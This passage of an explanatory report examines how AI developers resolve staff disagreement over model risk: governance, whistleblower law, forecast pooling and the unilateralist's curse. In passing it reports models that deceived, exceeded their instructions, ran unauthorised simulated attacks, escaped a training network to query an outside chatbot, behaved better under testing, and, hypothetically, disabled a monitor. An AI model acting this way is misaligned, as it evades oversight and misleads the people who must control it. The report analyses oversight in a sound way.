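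The follow-ups should change too. Anthropic could recontact everyone, or a random selection that includes people who said "unlikely". It could then publish the answers from before and after the conversations, and count missing answers separately. It could also decide in advance how many worrying answers would trigger stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz asked what that number would have been for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not said.

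Even a well-run survey should be one piece of evidence among several. METR suggests tracking how efficiently a company turns computing power into better models, and how much it spends on each input to research. These figures could show that progress is accelerating before staff agree that it is.

Other developers' published evidence is hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI reports how much work its agents do and how often they succeed at different kinds of research task, but these reports don't show whether it also polls its researchers before deciding that a model is below a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies' disclosures about how far they have automated research are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures. Anthropic's surveys attracted criticism because it published enough detail for outsiders to find the flaws. A company that asked its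 staff the same question but kept the answers private would have avoided that criticism, even if it had worded the question badly.

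## Who decides when a company's own people disagree?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, staff test a new model and argue over the results, but senior executives decide whether to release it. Neither company's published rules provide for a vote or let a worried minority block a release. Employees who lose the argument can sometimes take their concerns to the board or a regulator, or they can resign.

### From draft to decision

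Anthropic publishes the most detailed procedure. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other employees then look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.

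They decide first, then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic and who elect most of its board. A Risk Report needs the approval of the board and the trust only when Anthropic's reasons for going ahead depend heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models, an argument employees also disagree about.

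Since both the chief executive and the officer must approve a report, the officer seems to have a veto. But the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree, or for who can dismiss the officer.

Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so it can start using a new model internally between reports and review that decision later. If it concludes that an internal model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. By then, employees who objected to using the model might have been working with it for weeks.

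OpenAI's main advisory body is the Safety Advisory Group, a team of leaders from across the company. The group oversees OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company's leadership makes the final decision. In the framework's first version, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI assigned the technical work to a Preparedness team that reported to the group.

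That structure seems to have survived the upheavals of 2026. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. In November, however, the company still said that the group reviewed decisions and a board committee oversaw them.

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires an internal governance body to review the safety argument before the general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. Outsiders can't tell from the framework who would make the final decision if that body were split.

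### How sure does anyone have to be?

The standard of proof can matter as much as who applies it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned about Astra in August because tests and expert assessments could not rule out the critical level. More than three weeks passed before the company was confident that Astra had crossed that threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra* on September 1.

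When a company must act on any risk it can't rule out, a few worried experts may be enough to trigger stronger safeguards. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research counts as crossed only once the company determines that its models meet it, so those experts would have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Those two also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is no faster because of a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic says, reasonably, that it wants to detect runaway progress and has found this hard to define. Still, employees who think a model has crossed the threshold have to convince people who can propose changing it.

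Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. An employee could cite that commitment in an argument. Anthropic dropped it in February this year, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy is more flexible, which gives the company's leaders more discretion.

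### What happens to a minority view?

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto for safety staff | Apparently for the Responsible Scaling Officer, but nobody else | No, the Safety Advisory Group only recommends | None for individuals |
| Written minority opinions | No formal right, but the board and trust receive internal feedback | No published requirement | No published requirement |
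| Outside review | Compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on models above the automated-research threshold, or when the trust asks for it | Outside testing of the most capable models before release | Some outside testing |
| Publication | Risk Reports, with each redaction disclosed, and system cards | System cards | Model cards and reports on its framework |

Anthropic comes closest to recording dissent, but feedback is weaker than a minority opinion. Suppose 30 researchers comment on a draft and three think the company should not use the model at all. Their comments would reach the board after the decision, possibly among dozens of suggestions about wording and method. The chief executive would not have to answer them, and the public would probably never see them. After the Opus 4.6 survey, the board would have learned more from a short signed statement by each of the five employees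 who at first gave worrying answers than from the final count of zero.

Few employees can check the full argument, either. Anthropic used to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July it has promised to share them with at least 200 people, out of a workforce of more than 5,000. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. With this change, some employees may disagree with a decision without seeing the evidence that would prove them right or wrong.

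Outside reviewers could make up for this if they saw everything and finished in time. Anthropic gives them about 30 days to comment and does not yet require them to finish before the board and the trust consider the report. The trust approves the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. Outside review will become compulsory for any heavily redacted report if Anthropic decides that its models have crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic told investors in November that its models might soon cross it.

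METR's recent investigation of Anthropic was voluntary but went further than any previous independent assessment of a developer, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They note that METR had also planned to verify how much computing power went to safety work, but this check was dropped partway through. An employee who believed Anthropic was neglecting safety research would have wanted to know what it found.

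### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and on another of whether it reported what it had done.

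OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 at a bad time for its business, just before its annual developer event, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company seems to have made it alone. He argues that competitors might not be so careful, and that governments should assess such models.

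Outsiders know about the decision mainly from Jain's explanation. They don't know what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the board's committee got involved, or whether anyone senior argued for release. The announcement would have looked much the same whether the leadership agreed quickly or overruled half of its researchers. The case shows that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but not who wins when the results are ambiguous and people disagree.

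A team could also disagree about which model to compare a new one against. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model already on sale, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. One employee might want to block GPT-6.1 because it was worse than GPT-6. Another could accept the same test results but conclude that OpenAI should not be selling either model. OpenAI plans to keep using GPT-6.1's base model for future versions, so the same disagreement would soon come up again.

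### Stricter requirements and a delayed training run

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the checks a model must now pass. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account, explains that OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

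During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models off the internet because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, so before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether people can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Outside testers also test the most capable models before public release.

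This makes internal deployment a separate decision that someone has to defend. That should help employees who mainly fear a model escaping, because objecting at public release would be too late. But the Safety Advisory Group is allowed but not required to review the decisions at each stage, so a disputed model might advance without its review.

OpenAI has a clearer rule for disputes about publishing safety incidents. Any employee can propose that the company disclose one, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. 日本時事新聞 does not mention a similar right for employees to bring a disputed release to the group.

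OpenAI has also stopped work when its defences failed. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the company's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection. It now has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay in a future incident could come from people deciding whether to use it.

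On the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. A written case would give dissenters specific assumptions to challenge, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the framework when it published the paper.

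Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, for what Amodei said were security reasons. The company's policy requires a delay only in narrow cases. One is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model above its automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. In most other circumstances, executives can choose whether to wait. Outsiders don't know who proposed this delay, or whether any of the security staff thought six weeks was too short.

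Employees can also influence these choices without any formal process. In September, Altman told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the recent security incidents. Because these pressures coincided, nobody can say how much difference the resignations made.

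### Can the board overrule the chief executive?

A board can remove a chief executive on paper, but OpenAI's history shows how hard that may be. Its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and many said they would follow him to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

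The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the crisis for OpenAI, found that trust had broken down between Altman and the directors, and that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. People still often describe the crisis as a fight between safety and speed. Whatever the cause, the board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not keep him out when nearly the whole workforce opposed its decision.

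OpenAI has since given its directors a more specific role. Its first Preparedness Framework, published a month after the crisis, let the board reverse leadership's safety decisions. In 2024 the company created a Safety and Security Committee, which initially included Altman. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it the authority to delay a release. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Delaying one model should be much easier than dismissing a popular chief executive, because few employees are likely to resign over a delay of a few weeks.

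At Anthropic, the trust's strongest power is indirect. The trust elects most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. It can't veto an ordinary release under the safety policy, but since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. If several employees told the trustees that a report understated the danger, requesting a review would be far less drastic than trying to change the company's leadership.

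### Speaking up

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to support open criticism and to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of AI's risks were not yet regulated.

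Some of this has changed. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticising the company. Anthropic now promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees, or job candidates, from raising safety concerns in public. Neither change ends confidentiality obligations, so a former researcher may be free to say that a model is dangerous but not to publish the test results needed to convince others.

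Anthropic also lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose who receives the report, and if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the options must include at least one board member. The company promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation and update the board every quarter.

However, this channel is for breaches of the policy, and the policy lets the chief executive and the officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they follow every step but reach a conclusion an employee thinks is badly wrong, they have not breached the policy. The outside firm that checks Anthropic's compliance about once a year also looks only at procedure. The main formal way to raise a good-faith disagreement is therefore to give feedback on the draft.

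California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, the developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

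Here is how four complaints from a safety researcher at Anthropic would probably fare:

| Complaint | Breach of Anthropic's policy? | Protected by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will automate our research by 2028, and executives are planning for 2035" | No | No |
| "The Risk Report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and I think it is 10%" | Only if someone ignored the procedure | Uncertain, and more likely with evidence of a specific danger |
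| "Executives went ahead without the approval that the policy requires" | Yes | Only if this also breaks the law |
| "Tests show that this model can shut down hospitals, and we are about to release it anyway" | Possibly | Probably |

The third complaint may surprise employees, because a company could break one of its more ambitious voluntary promises without breaking the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it. But Anthropic covers the law's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI does something similar, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that its Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law demands.

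A forecast can become a legal matter if the company misrepresents it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If executives told the public that nobody on staff considered a model dangerous when they knew ten employees did, a safety researcher would have a much stronger case than one who merely thought the company's risk estimate was too low.

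Other laws have similar limits. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal activity or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give AI developers new duties, which will widen the range of violations employees can report. European Union law has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. None of these laws clearly protects an employee who tells a newspaper that the company's timeline is ten years too long.

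Closer monitoring could make even the protected channels feel risky. As a safeguard for automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. This could catch a spy or a misaligned agent, but it might also discourage an honest employee from collecting evidence for an anonymous complaint.

### Who has read the evidence?

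People can only disagree about evidence they see, and AI agents increasingly select that evidence. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that the company's monitoring system sends people between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of its internal coding agents' work. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000.

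Selective review is sensible when most transcripts are harmless and nobody could read them all. But AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, and agents also help to create safety tests and analyse the results. A cautious researcher and an optimistic one could argue about a model's behaviour without realising that neither has seen the worst example.

Human reviewers might also struggle in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, a team that read 50 a week would take almost two years to read them. The company would presumably bring in more people, but they would have to make decisions long before they had read everything.

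Companies have let outsiders test their AI monitors by planting bad behaviour for the monitors to find. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors, and they suggest planting flaws to see how many get past both. They also want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model, and to test those people with deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. If executives approved most of the flawed proposals, reserving these decisions for people would offer little protection, and neither would a right to dissent for employees who had relied on the same AI summaries as the executives.

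## How should a decision-maker act on divided forecasts?

An executive whose staff disagree about a model's risks can decide without working out who is right if every estimate supports the same decision, or if a short delay suits both optimists and pessimists. In other cases, the decision can depend on a technical detail, such as how the executive averages the estimates.

### Five estimates of one risk

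Take a hypothetical release. Five employees estimate the chance that a new model would cause severe harm if the company released it. Two say 1%, one says 2%, one says 5%, and Dana, a safety researcher, says 30%. To get a single figure the executive has to pool the answers, and three common methods give quite different results:

- **The median** is the middle answer, 2%.
- **The mean**, or linear pool, is the sum of the answers divided by five, 7.8%.
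- **The log-odds pool** is 3.3%. To calculate it, convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back into a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

If the benefit of releasing the model is 1 and severe harm would be a loss of 20, the expected value of a release is 1 − 20*p*, where *p* is the probability of severe harm. This is positive only if *p* is below 5%, so an executive who uses the median or the log-odds pool will release the model, while one who uses the mean will hold it back.

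Whether the disagreement matters depends on how large the harm would be relative to the benefit. If severe harm would be 3 times as large as the benefit, even Dana should favour release. If it would be more than 100 times as large, even the two people who said 1% should oppose release. The median and the mean lead to different decisions only when the harm would be between about 13 and 50 times as large as the benefit.

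The executive should therefore estimate that ratio before asking anyone to argue about probabilities. The ratio may be just as controversial, though, since a finance director might count only the harm to the company while Dana counts the harm to everyone.

### Mean or log odds?

According to the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the mean is the right choice when one expert has taken all the available information into account, the others have nothing to add, and nobody knows who that expert is. If each of the five employees is equally likely to be that expert, there is a one in five chance that the correct figure is 30%, which alone contributes 6 points to the mean. Even if the executive trusts Dana less than the others, giving her about a 10% chance of being that expert and dividing the rest equally among her colleagues, the average is still 5%.

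Log-odds pooling makes more sense if all five are partly right. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that it also responds much more to very low estimates. If one of the employees who said 1% had said 0.01%, the mean would fall only from 7.8% to 7.6%, but the log-odds pool would fall from 3.3% to 1.3%. This sensitivity is useful if the employee has good evidence that the model can't do the dangerous thing. But if the employee was just overconfident and answered "one in a million" instead of 1%, the log-odds pool would still fall to 0.5%.

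Log-odds pooling has performed very well on real forecasts, according to studies cited in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), which also stresses that the best method depends on how large a loss each kind of error causes. In the release decision, releasing a harmful model loses 19 (a benefit of 1 minus a harm of 20), while holding back a safe one loses 1. AI releases have also caused too few severe harms to show which method predicts them best.

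The mean can also differ depending on whether people pool their opinions before or after learning new facts, a weakness that *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes. For example, a reassuring test result might be only 60% as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. If the executive takes the mean first and then adjusts it for the result, the risk is 4.8%, and the company releases the model. If the five employees each adjust their own estimates first, the mean is 5.2%, and the company holds the model back. A manager who wanted the release could get it by withholding the result until everyone had given an estimate. Log-odds pooling gives 2.0% in either order.

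Dietrich and List conclude that the mean can fairly represent a group's opinions but is not the best way to use the group's evidence. To make the best use of that evidence, an executive has to know where the opinions came from.

### How much evidence do the five share?

Two experts each say that a danger has a 25% chance of being real. If they read the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, the combined probability is 25%. But *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows that it can be much lower or higher if they found separate evidence. If both started at 50%, each found evidence that divided the odds by three, and the combined probability is 10%. If both started at 10%, each found evidence that tripled the odds, and the combined probability is 50%.

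An executive who sees only two forecasts of 25% can't tell how much information the forecasters share, which affects how the forecasts should be combined. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives an example in which identical forecasts justify a combined probability of either 2/3 or 4/5, depending on this overlap.

The combined risk from the five employees' estimates is even more sensitive to the starting risk. If all five started from 2% and then found entirely separate evidence, the combined risk is 21%. If they started from 5%, it is 0.6%. Dana's 30% implies very strong evidence of danger if she started from 2%, because she has raised the odds 21-fold. With a 5% starting risk, the three lowest estimates imply fairly strong evidence of safety, which together outweighs her evidence of danger.

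Colleagues at one company usually share a lot of evidence, because they use the same model and read the same test reports. Dietrich and List think log-odds pooling suits people who have the same information but interpret it differently. But colleagues rarely know exactly the same things. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) finds that averaging can give shared information the right weight while giving too little to information only one person has. If only Dana has seen a particular test, every average will understate its importance.

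So the executive should also ask the five what they based their answers on. If four of them read the same two-page summary, the company has closer to two independent opinions than five.

### Waiting for a test

Now suppose the company could run a test that would reveal for certain whether the model would cause the harm. Running it would delay the release and reduce the benefit by a tenth. If the model passes, the company releases it and gains 0.9, and if it fails, the company withholds it and gains nothing. The expected value of testing first is therefore 0.9 × (1 − *p*).

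| Chance of severe harm | Release now | Never release | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 30% | −5.00 | 0 | 0.63 |

Testing first is better than immediate release for anyone who puts the risk above 0.1 ÷ 19.1, or about 0.5%. All five employees put it higher than that, so they should all want the test, even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of 30.

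The executive doesn't need to pool their estimates. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) discusses methods that leave a group's opinion as a range when its members disagree. A range of 1% to 30% doesn't determine whether releasing the model now is better than never releasing it, because the break-even point is 5%. But testing first is the best option at every point in the range.

This agreement depends on the test being perfect, the delay losing little of the benefit, and no rival releasing a similar model in the meantime. If the delay loses more than about 19% of the benefit, the two employees who said 1% would rather release the model immediately.

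The perfect test is the least realistic assumption, since some models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, though it never fails a safe one, the five employees no longer agree:

- The two who said 1% narrowly prefer to release the model now.
- The two who said 2% and 5% want to run the test and release the model if it passes.
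- Dana opposes release whatever the result. A pass would lower her estimate only from 30% to about 18%, and the break-even point after the delay is 4.5%.

The test would have to catch at least 89% of dangerous models for all five to accept its result. They can investigate that catch rate, so it is more useful to argue about than the risk itself. The company could train several models to hide a dangerous ability and count how many the test exposes. A model that learned to hide the ability on its own might be harder to catch, so the share exposed would probably be an upper limit on the true catch rate.

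Companies sometimes wait for information, as OpenAI did in August when it tightened security around Astra before it was sure how dangerous the model was. Disagreement among staff about Astra's abilities would have mattered less during those weeks, because the extra security made sense for anyone who thought the danger was plausible.

### Asking the outlier for reasons

Talking to Dana may take less effort than any test. She may have seen something her colleagues missed, or she may have interpreted "severe harm" more broadly than they did. She may not share her reasons in an ordinary meeting. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, cite research in which group members focused on information they all had and failed to share what each alone knew. *Tell Me Why* (2025) studies how to reward forecasters for their explanations as well as their probabilities.

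The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is one way to bring out these reasons without a meeting. Participants answer anonymously in rounds, with feedback between them, and a statistic such as the median of the final round becomes the group's answer. Dalkey explained in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that the aim is to stop dominant people from swaying the group and to reduce the pressure to conform.

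In 1968, RAND tested whether anonymous feedback improves group estimates, using 14 groups of 11 to 30 students. The students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style factual questions. Face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. The groups also tended to make larger errors on questions where their first answers were more spread out, which suggests that when forecasts range from 1% to 30%, the pooled figure could be badly wrong. But students guessing facts are quite different from engineers forecasting how a new kind of AI will behave, and nobody can look up the answers to the engineers' questions.

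Delphi groups also converge (Dalkey, 1968, *Experiments in Group Prediction*), and they can converge on a wrong answer. Dana might see that the median is 2%, lose confidence and lower her estimate to 5%. The mean would fall from 7.8% to 2.8%, and the company would release the model although nobody had learned anything about it. Fergus Bolger and George Wright warn in a review that consensus strongly influences the outcome of a Delphi exercise and can make that outcome less accurate when a minority is right.

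The feedback should therefore include people's reasons as well as the median. *The Delphi method*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, describes a version in which experts submit a justification with each forecast. If Dana explains that the model disabled a monitoring tool in one of her experiments, the two colleagues who said 1% might raise their estimates to 8%. The median would then be 8%, the log-odds pool 7.5% and the mean 10.6%, so the decision would be to hold the model back whichever method was used.

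The executive should ask the optimists for their reasons too, because Dana's colleagues may be as likely as she is to have misunderstood the question. Anthropic did not report doing this after its Opus 4.6 survey.

Collecting more forecasts is not a good substitute for asking forecasters for their reasons. In a forecasting experiment, Bolger and colleagues varied how many other people's opinions participants saw. The number affected how often participants changed their minds, but not how much their forecasts improved.

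### Setting the rule before seeing the answers

An executive who reads the five estimates before choosing how to pool them can pick the method that supports the decision they want. Someone under pressure to launch can accurately say that the typical employee sees only a 2% risk, while someone who wants a delay can quote the equally accurate average of 7.8%. The company can prevent this by choosing, before anyone gives an estimate, the pooling method, the break-even point and the test results that would stop a release.

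The company should also decide in advance when a delay will end. If each month of delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, a test that takes two months instead of one loses a fifth, and the two employees who said 1% would have preferred an immediate release. An end date protects them from a delay that keeps growing. Dana also needs protection, because the company could treat an unfinished test as a pass, so it should decide in advance what happens if there is no result by that date.

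But triggers set in advance can become outdated or turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic has already had to redefine its automated-research threshold. A company that could never change its triggers might have to stop work over something harmless, or carry on despite a new danger that the triggers didn't cover. One compromise would be to let executives tighten a trigger at any time but loosen it only for the next model. They could then correct a mistake without loosening the standard for a model they already wanted to release.

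### Planning for early and late arrival

Disagreement about timelines calls for a different approach, because a company can't run a test to find out when AI will automate its research. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by spreading their forecasts over a wide range of dates. Ord's median forecast was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. In August he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he could not rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

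Ord warns that uncertainty does not entitle anyone to pick the date they like best. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because the experts also think it might not erupt. The mayor also can't wait for the experts to be certain, because they may not be certain until the volcano erupts.

Ord recommends that governments and other institutions do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but he also defends slow projects. He gave it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. The same would be true of a five-year safety research programme. The programme would keep much less of its value for someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast that AI will probably surpass the best human researchers in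 2027. If the chance of early arrival is 80%, for example, the programme keeps only a fifth of its expected value.

Executives can avoid part of this dispute by choosing measures that help on both short and long timelines. In this made-up example, a company has the money for one safety project and scores how useful each would be:

| | If AI automates research by 2028 | If it takes until about 2040 |
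|---|---|---|
| Emergency containment for current models | 10 | 2 |
| Five-year research programme | 0 | 12 |
| Better monitoring and outside audits | 7 | 7 |

If both dates are equally likely, monitoring and audits have an expected score of 7, while the other projects score 6. But they rank first only when the chance of early arrival is between about 42% and 62%. An executive who is 80% sure of 2028 should choose emergency containment, which then scores 8.4. The advice to prefer measures that work on both timelines is therefore better for people who are unsure of the date than for those with strong evidence for one.

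A large developer could also fund all three projects, which would let employees with very different timelines each work on the one they think most urgent. Ord favours this kind of mixed portfolio for everyone working on AI risk. But a company can't split a single decision, such as whether to start next month's training run.

### Five companies that decide separately

A careful decision at one company may not be enough when several companies could release the same dangerous ability. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the problem. Several people or organisations each judge whether an action would be good for the world, and any of them can take it alone. If the action is harmful, it takes only one overoptimistic judgement for the harm to happen. When each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of making that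 mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five frontier developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, even if none of them is reckless or selfish. One company can't do much alone, because cutting its own chance of error from 10% to 1% lowers the overall chance only to 35%. If all five halved their chances of error, the overall chance would fall to 23%. This is a good argument for common safety standards, like those Amodei proposed in September.

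Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can share their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. Each can also discount its own optimism by considering what it would imply about the action's value if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the action's value to be above zero. With two actors, the threshold for each rises to 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and with four, to the full size of a typical error.

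Or the actors can defer to a vote or an institution while keeping their own opinions, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". If each of the five companies has an independent 10% chance of error, a majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

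These figures change if the companies make the same mistakes, as they probably will if all five rely on the same flawed test. The chance that at least one errs could then be as low as 10%, but the majority would also be wrong 10% of the time. A vote among developers also leaves out anyone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build, and Bostrom and colleagues note that this kind of exclusion can bias the result towards action.

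The model fits AI releases imperfectly. It assumes that the action is equally good or bad whoever takes it, but one company may have better safeguards than another. It also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but companies earn money from releases. This could lead all five to make the same mistake and raise the chance of a harmful release above 41%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied their contemporaries have often done great good, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history may not support their principle of conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. An AI company employee who publicly warns of a danger is in a similar position, and may be the one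 person among thousands who has overestimated it or the only one willing to speak about a danger that many see.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society can usually cope with individual overoptimism. A chemist should usually send a promising drug molecule on for further testing despite possible side effects, because many later tests are designed to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. A release that the company can withdraw within an hour is closer to the drug case than publishing a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), which nobody can take back.

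### The case against extra caution

Delaying a release can also cause harm. If the model would help defenders repair software that criminals are already attacking, waiting might forfeit half of the benefit instead of a tenth. Only employees who put the risk above about 2.6% would then favor testing first, so three of the five would want to release the model immediately.

A less careful rival weakens the argument for waiting too. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of releasing an equally dangerous model during the delay and causing the same harm. Waiting then prevents only half the expected harm, and the threshold for testing first rises from 0.5% to 1.1%. If the rival is almost certain to release its model, the delay prevents almost no harm, unless the test produces evidence that persuades the rival to stop. But every developer can make this argument about the others, so executives should have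 to say which rival they mean, how soon it could release such a model and how they know.

Extra caution can also give one person too much power. If any employee could block a release, one mistaken objection would be enough to stop a safe model. Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes in general create this reverse form of the unilateralist's curse. If five employees each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block a safe model 41% of the time, and fifty would block it more than 99% of the time.

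Even the mean gives Dana something close to a veto. If her four colleagues had all said 0%, her 30% would still have produced an average of 6% and stopped the release. She could also stop it by exaggerating. If she thought the risk was 10%, an honest answer would give a mean of 3.8% and allow the release, but answering 30% would prevent it. Similarly, an ally of the sales team could lower a log-odds pool by answering "one in a million". The median is much harder to manipulate, but it would stay at 2% even if Dana had proof that the model was dangerous.

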